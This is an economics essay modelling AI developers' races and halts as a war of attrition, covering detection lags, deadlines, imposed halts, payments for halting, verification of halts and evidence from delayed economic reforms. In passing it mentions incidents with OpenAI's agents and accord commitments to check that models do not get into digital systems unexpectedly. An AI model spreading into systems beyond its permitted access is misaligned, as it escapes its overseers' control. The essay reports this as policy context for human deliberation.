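If a halt takes 40 months to detect, a firm that expects a joint stop does best to stop too. If detection takes 12 months, the firm would rather continue and check whether its rival has stopped, so the joint stop fails, and stopping first is still worse than racing. If detection takes four months, a firm prefers stopping first to racing for ever.

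*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar warning about openness, using a different model. Competitors trade off a technology's safety against their speed, and an unsafe technology may harm them all. Revealing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, but it can also raise the risk if they learn that they are close.

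In the example in *Racing to Ruin*, though, faster news turns a possible joint stop into certain disaster only for firms that put the chance that their rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never makes the race certain. Below about 5%, neither way of stopping works, however fast the news travels.

These percentages are low because the race in the example is so deadly that even a small chance of a safe future justifies a stop. Suppose instead that λ is 0.24 a year, close to the 2% a month of the two-rival model. Suppose also that a firm's own development raises its profit at 20% a year and its rival's development lowers it at 15% a year. With an average lag of a month, a firm would then stop first only if it put the chance of a rational rival above about 18%. The threshold is higher because less danger makes racing more attractive.

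### Danger that adds up or outlasts development

The model makes two strong assumptions, that only the more advanced firm's technology creates risk and that the risk ends when development does. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh relax each in turn, for firms that observe each other perfectly and know that both are rational.

First they let risk depend on how many firms are still developing, as it would if each firm's experiments could go wrong independently. There is still a ceiling, but it depends only on the hazard one firm creates when developing alone. This follows from backward induction, because the last firm left compares its gain with its own hazard, and the other firms' decisions build on that.

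If each firm in the market-share example contributes half of the hazard, a firm developing alone faces half the hazard, and the ceiling rises from 3.5 years to 5.2. This is only an upper limit, so the firms might stop earlier, but the second firm's added hazard does not lower the ceiling.

The result is more troubling if the hazard rate stays for ever at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. Stopping then prevents the danger from growing but doesn't reduce it. The ceiling becomes the point where the percentage gain in profit falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard rate is rising. If the hazard rate is constant, λ′ is zero, so firms have no reason to stop however high the hazard is. In the market-share example, λ′/(r + λ) can never exceed 0.4, while the gain for a firm level with its rival stays at 0.8, so the argument no longer sets any ceiling.

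This version fits the case in which finished AI models are dangerous too. Companies would then have to switch off the systems they run and lose the profits that a stopped firm keeps in the war-of-attrition model.

### Restarts, more rivals and an unknown hazard

A real company can often resume development after a break. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts out of *Racing to Ruin* and say that allowing them would raise a different problem, sustaining restraint over time. They study this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and resume, and the danger depends on how far the best system is ahead of safety research. In that model, safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top development speed.

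If a joint race raised each firm's profit by 25% a year and safety research moved half as fast as the firms can (g = 1/2), keeping pace with safety research would halve that growth. Pacing would then be better for both firms once the hazard rate of racing exceeded 12.5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at low hazard rates, pacing is the only one at high rates, and both are equilibria in between. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even if it moved almost as fast as the firms can, racing would remain an equilibrium at some hazard rates.

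In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader stops at a distance of its choosing above the safe level, without waiting for its rival to stop, and stays there until its rival or safety research reaches it. Neither firm has to stop irreversibly, but each must be able to see the other's speed continuously. A single piece of conclusive news that the rival has stopped would not be enough.

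Adding firms barely weakens the argument for the case of perfect observation, but it makes holdouts more likely. If each firm has a 95% chance of being rational, the chance that all of them are is 90% with two firms and 77% with five. More firms can raise the risk in other ways. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that race for prizes under a common hazard, and in its calibrated cases the total risk rises with the number of laboratories.

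The same paper separates two reasons for racing: each laboratory wants to win the prizes, and each counts only its own share of the hazard. The probability of catastrophe is 12% without the contest for prizes, and 33% if the contest remains but each laboratory takes the whole hazard into account. The desire to win adds more risk in these figures, but it takes both motives to explain the fast race the paper starts from.

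The firms in *Racing to Ruin* also know exactly how the hazard rate depends on the technology. If the two firms in the market-share example thought the danger was half its true size, they would set their ceiling at 5.2 years instead of 3.5, and the chance of disaster by then would be 97% instead of 78%. Two firms that disagreed about the danger would have different ceilings, and the backward induction would fail if the more optimistic firm didn't want to stop when the other did.

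### Can anyone verify a halt?

In the model, news of a stop is always true and unambiguous. An announcement doesn't meet this standard, because a company could announce a stop and carry on in secret. The relevant lag is therefore the time it takes a rival to obtain proof of the stop.

It isn't always clear what a company would have to prove to show that it has halted. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, commits the company to "halt further development" at the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal rules for interrupting AI systems, describes what halting meant in practice in an August 2026 episode involving OpenAI's model Astra, and notes that development continued. It also cites a stricter legal definition of "full shutdown", which covers the training of a model, the model itself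 and every derivative that the developer controls. A rival that expected a full shutdown and saw only a pause in some work would have no reason to follow.

How quickly a rival could confirm a halt depends on what is halted. Customers notice at once when a company switches off a product, but a rival might not suspect a halt in training until the next model fails to appear. A halt in research is even harder to see, because research may need few chips.

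Large training runs are the easiest part to check, since they need many thousands of advanced chips in one place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" built on this fact. It would prevent training runs above an agreed size through technical limits, records that trace computing resources, and regulators with the power to act. The design borrows from nuclear and chemical weapons control and from financial regulation. The paper argues that the system is feasible but that the will to build it is missing.

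That is more optimistic than the technical literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could check that a developer trains its systems as it has declared, by rerunning part of the computation and comparing the results. Most of the techniques it discusses are not mature. If governments needed verification quickly, inspectors would probably need extensive access, such as permission to read the developer's code. Verification would be considerably harder if advanced development stopped needing large amounts of computing power, or if nobody monitored that power well enough.

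Chips are also only one source of progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because advances in one can make up for restrictions on another. He lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready for use, and some may be undesirable.

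Several of these methods are better at catching a violation than at confirming a halt. A whistleblower can show that a laboratory has broken its promise, but the absence of whistleblowers proves little. A firm deciding whether to follow a rival's halt may therefore be unable to tell whether the rival has stopped.

Barnett and Scher also list as open questions which computing resources governments would have to monitor after a halt began and how they could tell that nobody was using those resources to break it. Without answers, a rival could secretly restart its system even after others had confirmed the halt.

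A developer can make its own halt easier to see without waiting for the others. *Racing to Ruin* gives both firms the same detection lag, but the value of stopping first depends only on how quickly the rival learns of it. At the prior odds of 0.09, a firm whose rival could confirm its stop within a month on average would expect 1.43 from stopping first, against 1.18 from racing for ever. This holds however long the firm itself would take to learn that the rival had stopped. The firm could let inspectors in before it halted, so that proof could reach the rival soon afterwards. The rival would still have to trust the inspectors, who would have to stay because a single visit can't rule out a restart.

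## Does a deadline end the wait?

A government with inspectors inside AI companies could confirm a halt and also set a date by which every company must halt. Suppose both companies in the two-rival model know that an authority will stop them at date T if they are still running. Each then gets the imposed-halt payoff, J. If one company halts earlier, the danger ends and the authority drops the deadline.

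J could lie between the 6 for halting first and the 10 for outlasting the other. A company that halts first loses customers to its rival, but if the authority stops both at once, neither loses customers to the other. J would be below 6 if the authority fined the companies it had to stop, seized their equipment or kept them out of the market for longer than a company that had halted voluntarily.

### When the imposed halt is better than halting first

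If J is 9, the deadline is 12 months away and the risk of disaster is 2% a month, the companies have a 79% chance of reaching the deadline without one. Waiting for the deadline is therefore worth at least 0.79 × 9 = 7.1, while halting now is worth 6. So neither company halts, even if it is certain the other won't.

With a more distant deadline, waiting is worth less. It is worth no more than halting when the chance of reaching the deadline safely is 6/9, or two-thirds, which is the case about 20.3 months before the date. In general, nobody halts voluntarily in the last

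ln(J/L)/λ months

For J = 8, this quiet period lasts 14.4 months. Before it begins, each company halts at 3% a month, just as it would without a deadline. A company that reaches the start of the quiet period has an expected payoff of 6, the same as at any other moment of the waiting game, so the deadline gives it no reason to change its behavior before then.

For J = 9, a deadline 12 months away gives a 21% chance of disaster, compared with 25% without a deadline. A deadline 20 months away gives 33%, because neither company has any reason to halt during those 20 months. The two effects balance at 14.4 months, so a nearer deadline lowers the risk and a more distant one raises it. The increase shrinks if the deadline is many years off, because one of the companies will probably have halted before the quiet period starts.

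The companies lose nothing from the 20-month deadline. Each has a two-thirds chance of getting 9, which is worth slightly more than the 6 it could expect without a deadline. The extra risk falls on everyone else, who would suffer from a disaster and get nothing from an orderly halt.

Each company could also expect a payoff of 8 if they tossed a coin on the first day and the loser halted. If an authority promised to toss the coin in 14.4 months, both companies would wait for it, at a 25% risk of disaster, so they would be no safer than with no authority.

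The quiet period lasts longer if the companies earn money by running their systems. If each earns 0.06 a month, it lasts almost 35 months for J = 9, and the chance of a disaster during it is 50%.

A fixed date also means λ no longer cancels out. With J = 9 and a deadline 12 months away, cutting λ from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of disaster from 21% to 11%.

### When the imposed halt is worse

Now let J be 3. A company that is still running on the last day would rather halt than let the authority stop it, but it would like even more for its rival to halt. Assume that each has one last chance to halt, without seeing what the other does, and that a company that halts then gets 6 even if the other halts too. If the rival halts with probability p, running on is worth 10p + 3(1 − p). This equals 6 when

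p = (L − J)/(F − J) = 3/7

So each company has a 43% chance of halting on the last day. At 3% a month, the same chance would take more than 18 months to build up. The probability that both hold out until the authority stops them is 4/7 × 4/7 = 16/49, or about 33%. If the authority's halt were as bad as a disaster (J = 0), each company would halt with a probability of 60% and both would hold out 16% of the time, as in the one-shot game of chicken.

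Each company halts at 3% a month right up to this rush, the same rate as without a deadline, because it expects 6 on the last day whether it halts or not. The deadline cuts off the waits that would have lasted longer. If it is 12 months away, disaster comes first 15% of the time, and the authority has to step in 12.5% of the time.

| Time to the deadline | Chance of disaster, J = 3 | Chance of disaster, J = 8 | Chance of disaster, J = 9 |
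|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 12 months | 15% | 21% | 21% |
| 20 months | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 36 months | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| No deadline | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A harsh deadline is safer than a generous one in every row, but the figures for J = 3 depend on the assumption about ties. Suppose that two companies that both halt on the last day get 8 each, because neither gains on the other. Each then halts on that day with a probability of 60%, and reaching it is worth 7.2. That is more than the 6 for halting earlier, so neither company halts in the last nine months before that day, and the chance of disaster with a 12-month deadline rises from 15% to 18%. An authority that wanted early halts would have to treat a company that halts on the last day worse than one that halted months before.

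### Unequal rivals and a fixed end

Hendricks and colleagues study this kind of game in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*. Their game can have a fixed end, and if both players are still waiting then, each gets a terminal payoff. The payoff for giving way falls over time. If it drops below the terminal payoff before the end, players give way at random times up to that point. After that, if both are still in the game, they wait for the end. In the example with J = 9, players stop giving way 20.3 months before the deadline.

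They add that the random waiting can occur only if both players reach that point at the same moment, which is likely only when they are alike. This matters a good deal for real companies. For the unequal companies A (payoffs 6 and 10) and B (4 and 12), with J at 9 for both, the quiet period is 20.3 months for A and 40.5 months for B. B's is longer because it gets so little by halting. If the deadline is 21 months away, B certainly won't halt. A knows this, and waiting for the deadline is worth only 5.9 to it, compared with 6 for halting, so it halts at once.

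The same reasoning works backwards from any later date. B never halts because it knows that A soon will, and A halts on the first day because it knows that B won't. Without a deadline, A and B could also each wait for a random length of time, with B more likely to halt first. A distant deadline rules out both this and the case in which B halts at once.

The prediction depends on the exact deadline, though. If the deadline were 20 months away instead of 21, both companies would wait for it, with a 33% chance of disaster. A real company wouldn't know its own payoffs, let alone its rival's, well enough to tell these two cases apart.

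When the terminal payoff is lower than the payoff for giving way, as with J = 3, Hendricks and colleagues find no equilibrium with random waiting in continuous time. Their example is an oil company that loses its lease if it hasn't drilled by a certain date. Every player would rather give way just before the end than reach it, but in continuous time there is no last moment before the end. An equilibrium exists if players act in steps, for example once a day, which is why the calculation above needs a last day and a rule about ties.

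### Can a deadline come too soon?

In the two-rival model the companies learn nothing by waiting, so the best deadline for them and for everyone else is today. This changes if each company knows something that the other needs to know. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) models two firms that must adopt a common technical standard. Each firm gains a private benefit if its own standard wins. Each knows whether its own standard is good or poor, and a good standard is worth more to both firms than the private benefit. At most one standard is good. A firm with a poor standard should therefore give way to a rival with a good one, but the rival can't prove that its standard is good. Delay hurts both firms, and if neither gives way by the deadline, a coin toss picks the standard.

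AI developers might be in a similar position if they disagreed about whose system was safe enough to keep running, since each knows its own system's faults best.

In this model, a firm with a good standard never gives way. A firm with a poor one gives way at random, at an increasing rate, because each month that its rival holds out makes it more likely that the rival's standard is good. Shortly before the deadline, concessions stop because the coin toss is near enough to be worth waiting for. On the last day, a firm with a poor standard gives way if it has become fairly sure that its rival's is good. Damiano and colleagues call the wait before this concession stalling. If the firm still doubts its rival's standard, it lets the coin toss decide, which they call deadlock.

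To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the private benefit is 1, that a good standard is worth 2 more to each firm than a poor one, and that delay costs each firm 0.1 a month. A firm with a poor standard starts out 70% sure that its rival's is poor too. By their formulas, it is willing to give way on the last day only once this figure has dropped to 50%. The length of the deadline then has these effects:

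- If the deadline is less than two months away, nobody gives way and the coin decides.
- Between two and about five months, a firm may give way early on, but anyone still holding out at the end leaves the matter to the coin.
- Between about five and 7.6 months, a firm with a poor standard may also give way on the last day, and the longer the deadline, the more likely this is.
- From 7.6 months on, it is sure to give way by the last day.

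The best deadline is 7.6 months, with five months of gradual concessions followed by two and a half months without any. A longer deadline only adds delay, and with a somewhat shorter one the coin flip selects the worse standard more often. When the firms are fairly willing to believe each other, or are almost certain that both standards are poor, it is best to decide immediately.

Damiano and colleagues get much the same results when the firms discount the future instead of paying for each month of delay. A shared risk of disaster works like a discount rate, so their argument for allowing some time should apply to it too. But the argument considers only the firms' own interests. People outside the firms bear the risk during those 7.6 months and may care little which standard wins. The benefit also depends on a fixed date. A deadline that could arrive at any moment, at a constant rate, is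 never better than both having no deadline and deciding at once.

Reputation is another reason for last-minute deals. Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016) studies two bargainers who may each be obstinate, as in Abreu and Gul's model, and who don't know exactly when the deadline will arrive. Bargainers who aren't obstinate still hold out, at the risk of losing the deal, and many deals come just before the deadline. When obstinate bargainers are very rare and each insists on a fixed share, being more patient gives a bargainer no advantage. Last-minute deals are common enough in bargaining that experimenters have studied them in the laboratory.

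Fanning (2016), in the *Supplement to “Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines”*, extends the results to cases where both sides know the deadline but not how long a deal will take to carry out. The example is the last day on which sports teams may transfer players, when two teams can agree before midnight and still lose the deal because one hasn't finished the paperwork. Switching off a widely used AI system would also take time, and a company that began on the last day might not finish. With J = 3, a company would have good reason to start earlier, so the halts might be spread over the last few weeks.

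### Deadlines that can move

All these results assume that the deadline is fixed. Damiano and colleagues explicitly assume that the parties can neither leave before the deadline nor extend it, although in practice they could renegotiate both commitments.

Suppose the two companies know there is only an even chance that the authority will keep to a 12-month deadline. If it doesn't, they go back to waiting with no deadline. With J = 9, reaching the date is now worth 7.5, the average of 9 and 6. That is still enough to stop both companies from halting during the last 11 months, and half the time the authority then does nothing. The total chance of disaster is 30%, compared with 21% if the deadline is certain and 25% if there is none. With these payoffs, a 12-month deadline lowers the total chance of disaster only if the authority is at least 81% likely to keep to it.

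Doubt weakens a harsh deadline less. With J = 3 and the same even chance, each company's probability of halting on the last day falls from 43% to 27%. The total chance of disaster rises from 15% to 18%, still well below 25%.

An authority that keeps extending a generous deadline can make a disaster much more likely if the companies believe it each time. If it sets a new 12-month deadline every year with J = 9, neither company ever has a reason to halt. After three years, the chance that a disaster has happened is 51%, compared with 24% with no deadlines.

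The companies would not ask for these extensions. Each prefers getting 9 on the last day to returning to the waiting game, which is worth 6, and during the quiet period both would like the authority to stop them sooner. In Damiano and colleagues' model, too, the parties would skip straight to the end as soon as the quiet period begins. With J = 3, two companies that have both held out would much rather have an extension, because they would get 6 instead of 3. A harsh deadline works better if the authority keeps to it, but it gives both companies a reason to press for more time. If they expect to get it, they are less likely to halt on the last day.

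### Deadlines that rivals set themselves

Two companies could also agree to halt together on a certain date, with no authority to enforce the agreement. On that date, each would get 10 if it kept running its system while the other halted, so they would be back in the game of chicken. The date would matter only if something else, such as a contract with heavy penalties, deterred them from breaking the promise.

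A company that announces a date for its own halt weakens its position. If its rival believes that it will halt in 12 months, the rival can wait until then, with an expected payoff of 10 × 0.79 = 7.9. The announcing company then gains nothing by continuing for the 12 months and does better to halt at once.

An ultimatum might work better. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015) studies negotiators who say they will make no more concessions and will leave unless the other side accepts. The threats are credible because ordinary negotiators can pass for obstinate ones. A company could tell its rival to halt by March or face a competitor that will never halt. If the rival believed this, it would halt, since 6 is better than running until the disaster. But both companies can issue such an ultimatum, and then each has to decide whether the other means it.

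A start-up that is about to run out of cash should halt at once if its rival knows the date, but if the date is secret, the start-up may do better to hold out until the money is gone. Damiano and colleagues cite a model by Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan in which each bargainer knows only its own deadline, demands everything until that deadline arrives, and then concedes everything.

When Anthropic delayed its next model, it set a date for starting again. Amodei said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News. But a rival that expects Anthropic to start training in January or soon after has no lasting halt to match and no deadline of its own.

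### The dates in the White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. It contained no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. By the same day, the companies are to announce how they will check that their models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

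The companies' leaders and the chairs of the task force agreed on the dates in a non-binding accord, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a date carries no penalty.

In the model, this is the borderline case in which J equals L. No authority halts anyone on 31 December, so a company still running the next day is in the same waiting game as before, which is worth 6 to it. The quiet period has zero length, and no company has a reason to halt on the last day. The chance of disaster stays at 25% unless the new controls make the systems safer or make it easier for rivals to confirm a halt.

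A penalty alone would not turn these dates into the kind of deadline that ends a wait. If the government ordered any company without an auditor to stop running its most advanced systems, both rivals could hire auditors and keep their systems running.

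## Do incidents, regulators or payments end the wait?

Most outside interventions have no fixed date. A government order for every company to halt might come next month, in three years or never, and nobody can predict when an accident will frighten the companies into stopping. Somebody might also pay a company to halt first.

### A halt that could come at any time

Suppose that each month there is a chance q that an outside party halts both companies in the two-rival model, leaving each with the imposed-halt payoff, J. A company that waits another month still risks λL, and still gains F − L if the other halts. It now also gains J − L if the outside party steps in. It is indifferent between halting and waiting when

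λL = h(F − L) + q(J − L), so h = [λL − q(J − L)]/(F − L)

The last term in the brackets is the expected gain from outside rescue, which lowers each company's own halting rate. With λ at 2% a month and payoffs of 6 and 10, each company halts at 3% a month when q is zero. If J is 9 and q is 3%, the expected gain from rescue is 0.09 a month. This offsets three-quarters of the 0.12 that a company loses by bearing the risk for a month, so each company halts at only 0.75% a month. The wait now ends at a rate of 6.5% a month, with 2 points from disaster, 3 from the outside party and 1.5 from the two companies. The chance of disaster is 2/6.5, or 31%, compared with 25% without an outside party.

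At q = 4%, the prospect of an imposed halt offsets the whole loss from waiting, so neither company ever halts voluntarily. A third of the time, disaster then happens before the outside party steps in. Raising q further reduces the risk, because there are no voluntary halts left to displace, and at 12% a month the chance of disaster falls to 14%. With J at 9, an imposed halt has to be more than three times as likely as disaster before the companies' rivalry is safer than it would be with no prospect of an imposed halt.

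| Monthly chance of an imposed halt (q) | J = 3 | J = 7 | J = 8 | J = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1% | 19% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| 3% | 13% | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| 4% | 11% | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 6% | 9% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| 12% | 5% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

A rare imposed halt raises the total risk of disaster when J is above the midpoint of L and F, which is 8 here, and lowers it when J is below. Each company expects a payoff of 6 for as long as it is willing to halt, so the pair expects 12 whatever the outside party does. A voluntary halt is worth 16 to the pair and an imposed halt is worth 2J. To keep the average at 12, disaster has to become more likely if 2J is more than 16 and less likely if 2J is less than 16. When J is below 6, the companies halt sooner to avoid an imposed halt. With J = 3 and q = 3%, each halts at a rate of more than 5% a month.

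These figures assume that the companies know q. Expecting an imposed halt that never comes does a great deal of harm. If they expect a 3% chance of a generous halt each month but nobody ever imposes one, each still halts at only 0.75% a month, and disaster comes first 57% of the time. An imposed halt that neither company expects always helps. If the 3% chance is real but neither expects it, each goes on halting at 3% a month, and the chance of disaster falls to 18%.

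An outside party may also be able to stop only one company. Suppose a regulator is equally likely to stop either, the company it stops ends up with 6, as if it had halted first, and the other gets 10. Each company then expects an average of 8 from an order, which is the borderline case, so the chance of disaster stays at 25% for any q up to 6%. The same happens if the regulator can reach only company A. B then benefits if either A halts or the regulator stops A, and in equilibrium A's own halting rate falls by exactly q. An order lowers the risk if it leaves the stopped company worse off than a voluntary halt would. If that company gets 3 instead of 6, a 3% chance of an order reduces the chance of disaster to about 20%.

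### Warning incidents

A warning incident is an accident that alarms both companies but that both survive. It can bring about a halt only indirectly, by changing what the companies believe about λ or by increasing what they lose by waiting.

The two companies that put the risk at 1% a month when it is really 2% face a 40% chance of disaster. If warning incidents happen at a rate of 4% a month and the first one reveals the true risk, that chance falls to 33%. Disaster comes before any warning or halt 22% of the time. A warning comes first 44% of the time, and the companies then halt at the same rate as well-informed companies and face a 25% chance of disaster. Even very frequent warnings couldn't bring the overall chance below 25%, because well-informed companies still run that risk.

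Unlike an imposed halt, a warning of this kind gives neither company a reason to wait for it, because each expects 6 after the warning, the same as from halting today. They would have a reason to wait if people expected the company whose system caused the accident to halt. The accident would then determine which company halts first, and if it were equally likely to happen to either company, each would expect 8 from it. If the companies anticipate this, the total stays at 25%, as it does with the regulator that stops one company.

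An incident can also make companies halt sooner because waiting then does them more harm. Insurers may charge more, customers may want extra checks and staff may leave.

But incidents can also delay a halt. If an accident ends without much damage, the companies may start to underestimate the risk and halt more slowly. An incident may also persuade them that the government is about to act. If they expect the government to treat everyone alike and leave each with 9, their halting rates drop as soon as they start to expect it.

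### Paying the first to halt

If somebody promises a payment worth 2 to whichever company halts first, L rises from 6 to 8. A company that waits then has more to lose (0.16 a month instead of 0.12) and less to gain by outlasting the other (2 instead of 4), so each halts at a rate of 8% a month instead of 3%. The average wait falls from 12.5 months to 5.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to 11%.

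The payer owes the money only if a company halts before disaster, so the expected payment is about 1.8. If a disaster would also cost outsiders 100, their expected loss falls from 25 to 11, so they would gain much more than they paid.

A payment from the rival would have an even larger effect. Suppose the companies agree that whichever halts first receives 2 from the other. Both then end up with 8, and neither has a reason to wait. Similarly, in Alesina and Drazen's model of delayed reform, splitting taxes equally ends the delay at once. The companies would still need an enforceable contract and proof of each other's halts.

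The payment has to be tied to the right event. Compensating companies that an authority has stopped raises J, not L. With q at 3%, raising J from 7 to 9 in this way would increase the chance of disaster from 21% to 31%. A subsidy that raises L and F in the same proportion does not change the halting rate, which depends only on their ratio.

A scheme announced too far ahead can also raise the risk. If the authority announces today that it will start paying in a year, and won't pay anyone who halts before then, each company would rather wait for the scheme than halt now for a payoff of 6. Nobody halts for twelve months, which carry a 21% chance of disaster, and the total risk comes to 30%, higher than with no scheme. With these payoffs, the scheme has to begin within about eight and a half months of the announcement to lower the total risk. The authority can avoid the problem by paying anyone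 who halts on or after the day of the announcement.

A company could take a payment for halting its system and then restart it, so the payer would do better to pay in instalments for as long as the system stays off. A standing offer would also reward anyone who built a dangerous system in order to be paid for halting it.

### What happened when countries delayed reform

There have been too few observed standoffs between AI developers to test any of this. The closest evidence comes from delayed economic reforms, such as France's in the 1920s, where economists have studied both crises and outside money.

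Drazen and Grilli argued in *The Benefit of Crises for Economic Reforms* (a 1990 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993) that a crisis can leave a country better off. Very high inflation hurts everyone, but it also makes holding out more painful, so one group gives way sooner. Policies that make inflation easier to live with, such as raising wages and pensions automatically with prices, therefore delay reform. In their model, these policies don't change expected welfare, because the longer delay cancels the benefit of the protection. In the two-rival model, income earned while waiting leaves expected welfare unchanged for the same reason.

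Outside money can either shorten or prolong the wait. Casella and Eichengreen (1996) found this in *Can Foreign Aid Accelerate Stabilisation?* by adding foreign aid to Alesina and Drazen's model. Aid that arrives without warning does not change the date of reform, because it cuts the costs of waiting and conceding in the same proportion.

Expected aid encourages groups to concede earlier because it will make conceding cheaper, but it also encourages them to hold out until the money arrives, because the saving begins only then. The first effect is stronger for groups that suffer a lot from inflation, and the second for groups that suffer little. The groups that suffer most concede first, so the longer the struggle has lasted, the more likely it is that only groups that suffer little remain. Early aid therefore speeds up reform and late aid delays it.

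The latest date at which aid can be announced without causing delay doesn't depend on the size of the aid. In one example, each group's cost from inflation lies anywhere between 1 and 10, the loser pays the whole bill, and the interest rate is 20% a period. The announcement then has to come within 6.4 periods. Only the toughest eighteenth of all possible groups would still be holding out by then, so in this example few struggles would last long enough for an announcement to come too late. The more likely mistake is a long gap between promise and payment, which donors often leave. The Dawes Loan reached Germany in 1924 after some five years of inflation, and Western governments debated aid to Russia for more than a year before they assembled $24 billion in 1992.

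Casella and Eichengreen also consider aid that donors pay only once the country has reformed, which is the nearest match to paying the first company to halt. If the promise is credible, every type of group concedes earlier. They doubt that donors can keep such promises, because after the first instalment donors are under pressure to continue paying even if the country breaks the agreement. They also assume that everyone knows when the aid will arrive, and note that an uncertain date would complicate the analysis because the groups would revise their estimates as time passed. A constant chance q avoids that difficulty, but a real government's readiness to act would probably change.

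### Testing the idea on data

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the war of attrition on up to 44 years of annual data (1960 to 2003) from a large sample of rich and developing countries. They counted a country as in a fiscal crisis when its deficit exceeded 4.75% of GDP, the cutoff for the worst quarter of recorded deficits, and in an inflation crisis when prices rose by more than about 14% a year. They measured how far the deficit or inflation fell over the next one to four years, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year.

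Deficits fell by 1.5 percentage points of GDP more in the year after a crisis than otherwise, and by a further 1.9 points in presidential systems. Cuts were also larger under governments that faced fewer constraints, and early in a government's term. Programmes run by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries on condition that they reform, had a weak effect at best. This result is hard to interpret because the IMF goes to countries that are already struggling.

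Part of the apparent effect of a crisis is probably that a deficit among the worst on record tends to be smaller the following year, even if nobody has conceded anything. This applies to presidential and parliamentary countries alike, so the difference between them is better evidence for the waiting game. That difference suggests that a crisis does most when somebody has the power to overrule those who are still holding out. *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?*, a column reposted by Credit Writedowns, makes the related argument that political crises bring about more reform than economic ones.

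Earlier studies that Alesina and colleagues review gave mixed results. Drazen and Easterly found that the countries ranked worst on inflation later overtook others, but they did not find this for deficits or growth. Hamann and Prati found that, in countries with inflation above 40% a year, reforms were more likely to succeed when inflation was higher, but not when it had lasted longer. One explanation is that people had learned to protect themselves, as Drazen and Grilli's argument about indexation would suggest.

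The strongest evidence against the idea that crises bring reform is in *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Onorato and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares countries that had financial crises with countries that had not, before and after the crises, in a panel of 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. The panel includes 306 crises, mostly banking and inflation crises and defaults on foreign debt. The paper covers seven kinds of reform, such as opening up trade and loosening controls on banks, in the year of a crisis and the four years after it. Crises had no effect on reform in democracies, while in autocracies reform went backwards in several sectors, perhaps because rulers who feared being overthrown tried to please powerful business interests.

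These two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. A large deficit is a bill that somebody must pay, while a government that faces a banking crisis can leave its trade rules alone. An AI accident could resemble either. If it makes the systems more expensive to run, the companies have a bill too. If it only makes people angry, governments may protect the companies they depend on.

### When nobody survives

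In all these studies, the countries survived the crisis and could try again. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, no firm is left to learn from the disaster, so the research on crises can apply only to warning incidents that come before it. If the chance of a warning is 4% a month, the chance of disaster is 2% a month and nobody halts, the disaster comes without any warning a third of the time.

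People also feel the cost of inflation every month, and each group has a fair idea of its own losses, but the risk of an AI disaster is invisible until the disaster happens. A long wait in France in the 1920s made the groups steadily poorer, whereas two AI companies can run a high risk for years and feel richer throughout. The finding that crises speed up concessions therefore probably overstates how quickly rivals give way to a danger they can't feel.

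The argument for paying on results applies better here, because it depends only on the payoffs for halting and outlasting and doesn't require anyone to suffer first. Casella and Eichengreen's warning about late aid also applies, and it is more serious for AI because each month of delay adds a risk that no later payment can undo.

### Who could order a halt in late 2026?

The European Commission has the clearest power to act against a particular AI model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can also restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September, after a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission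 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls a recall the strongest measure in the Act.

A recall would stop one company's model, and only in the EU. The developer could keep training and could still sell the model elsewhere. The Commission could open a case against each developer, but it has few staff for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

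In the two-rival model, the regulator can stop one company at a time. If companies expect to lose about as much from a recall as from halting voluntarily, the threat of a recall doesn't change the total risk. The threat lowers the risk if a recalled company also pays a large fine or loses its customers' trust.

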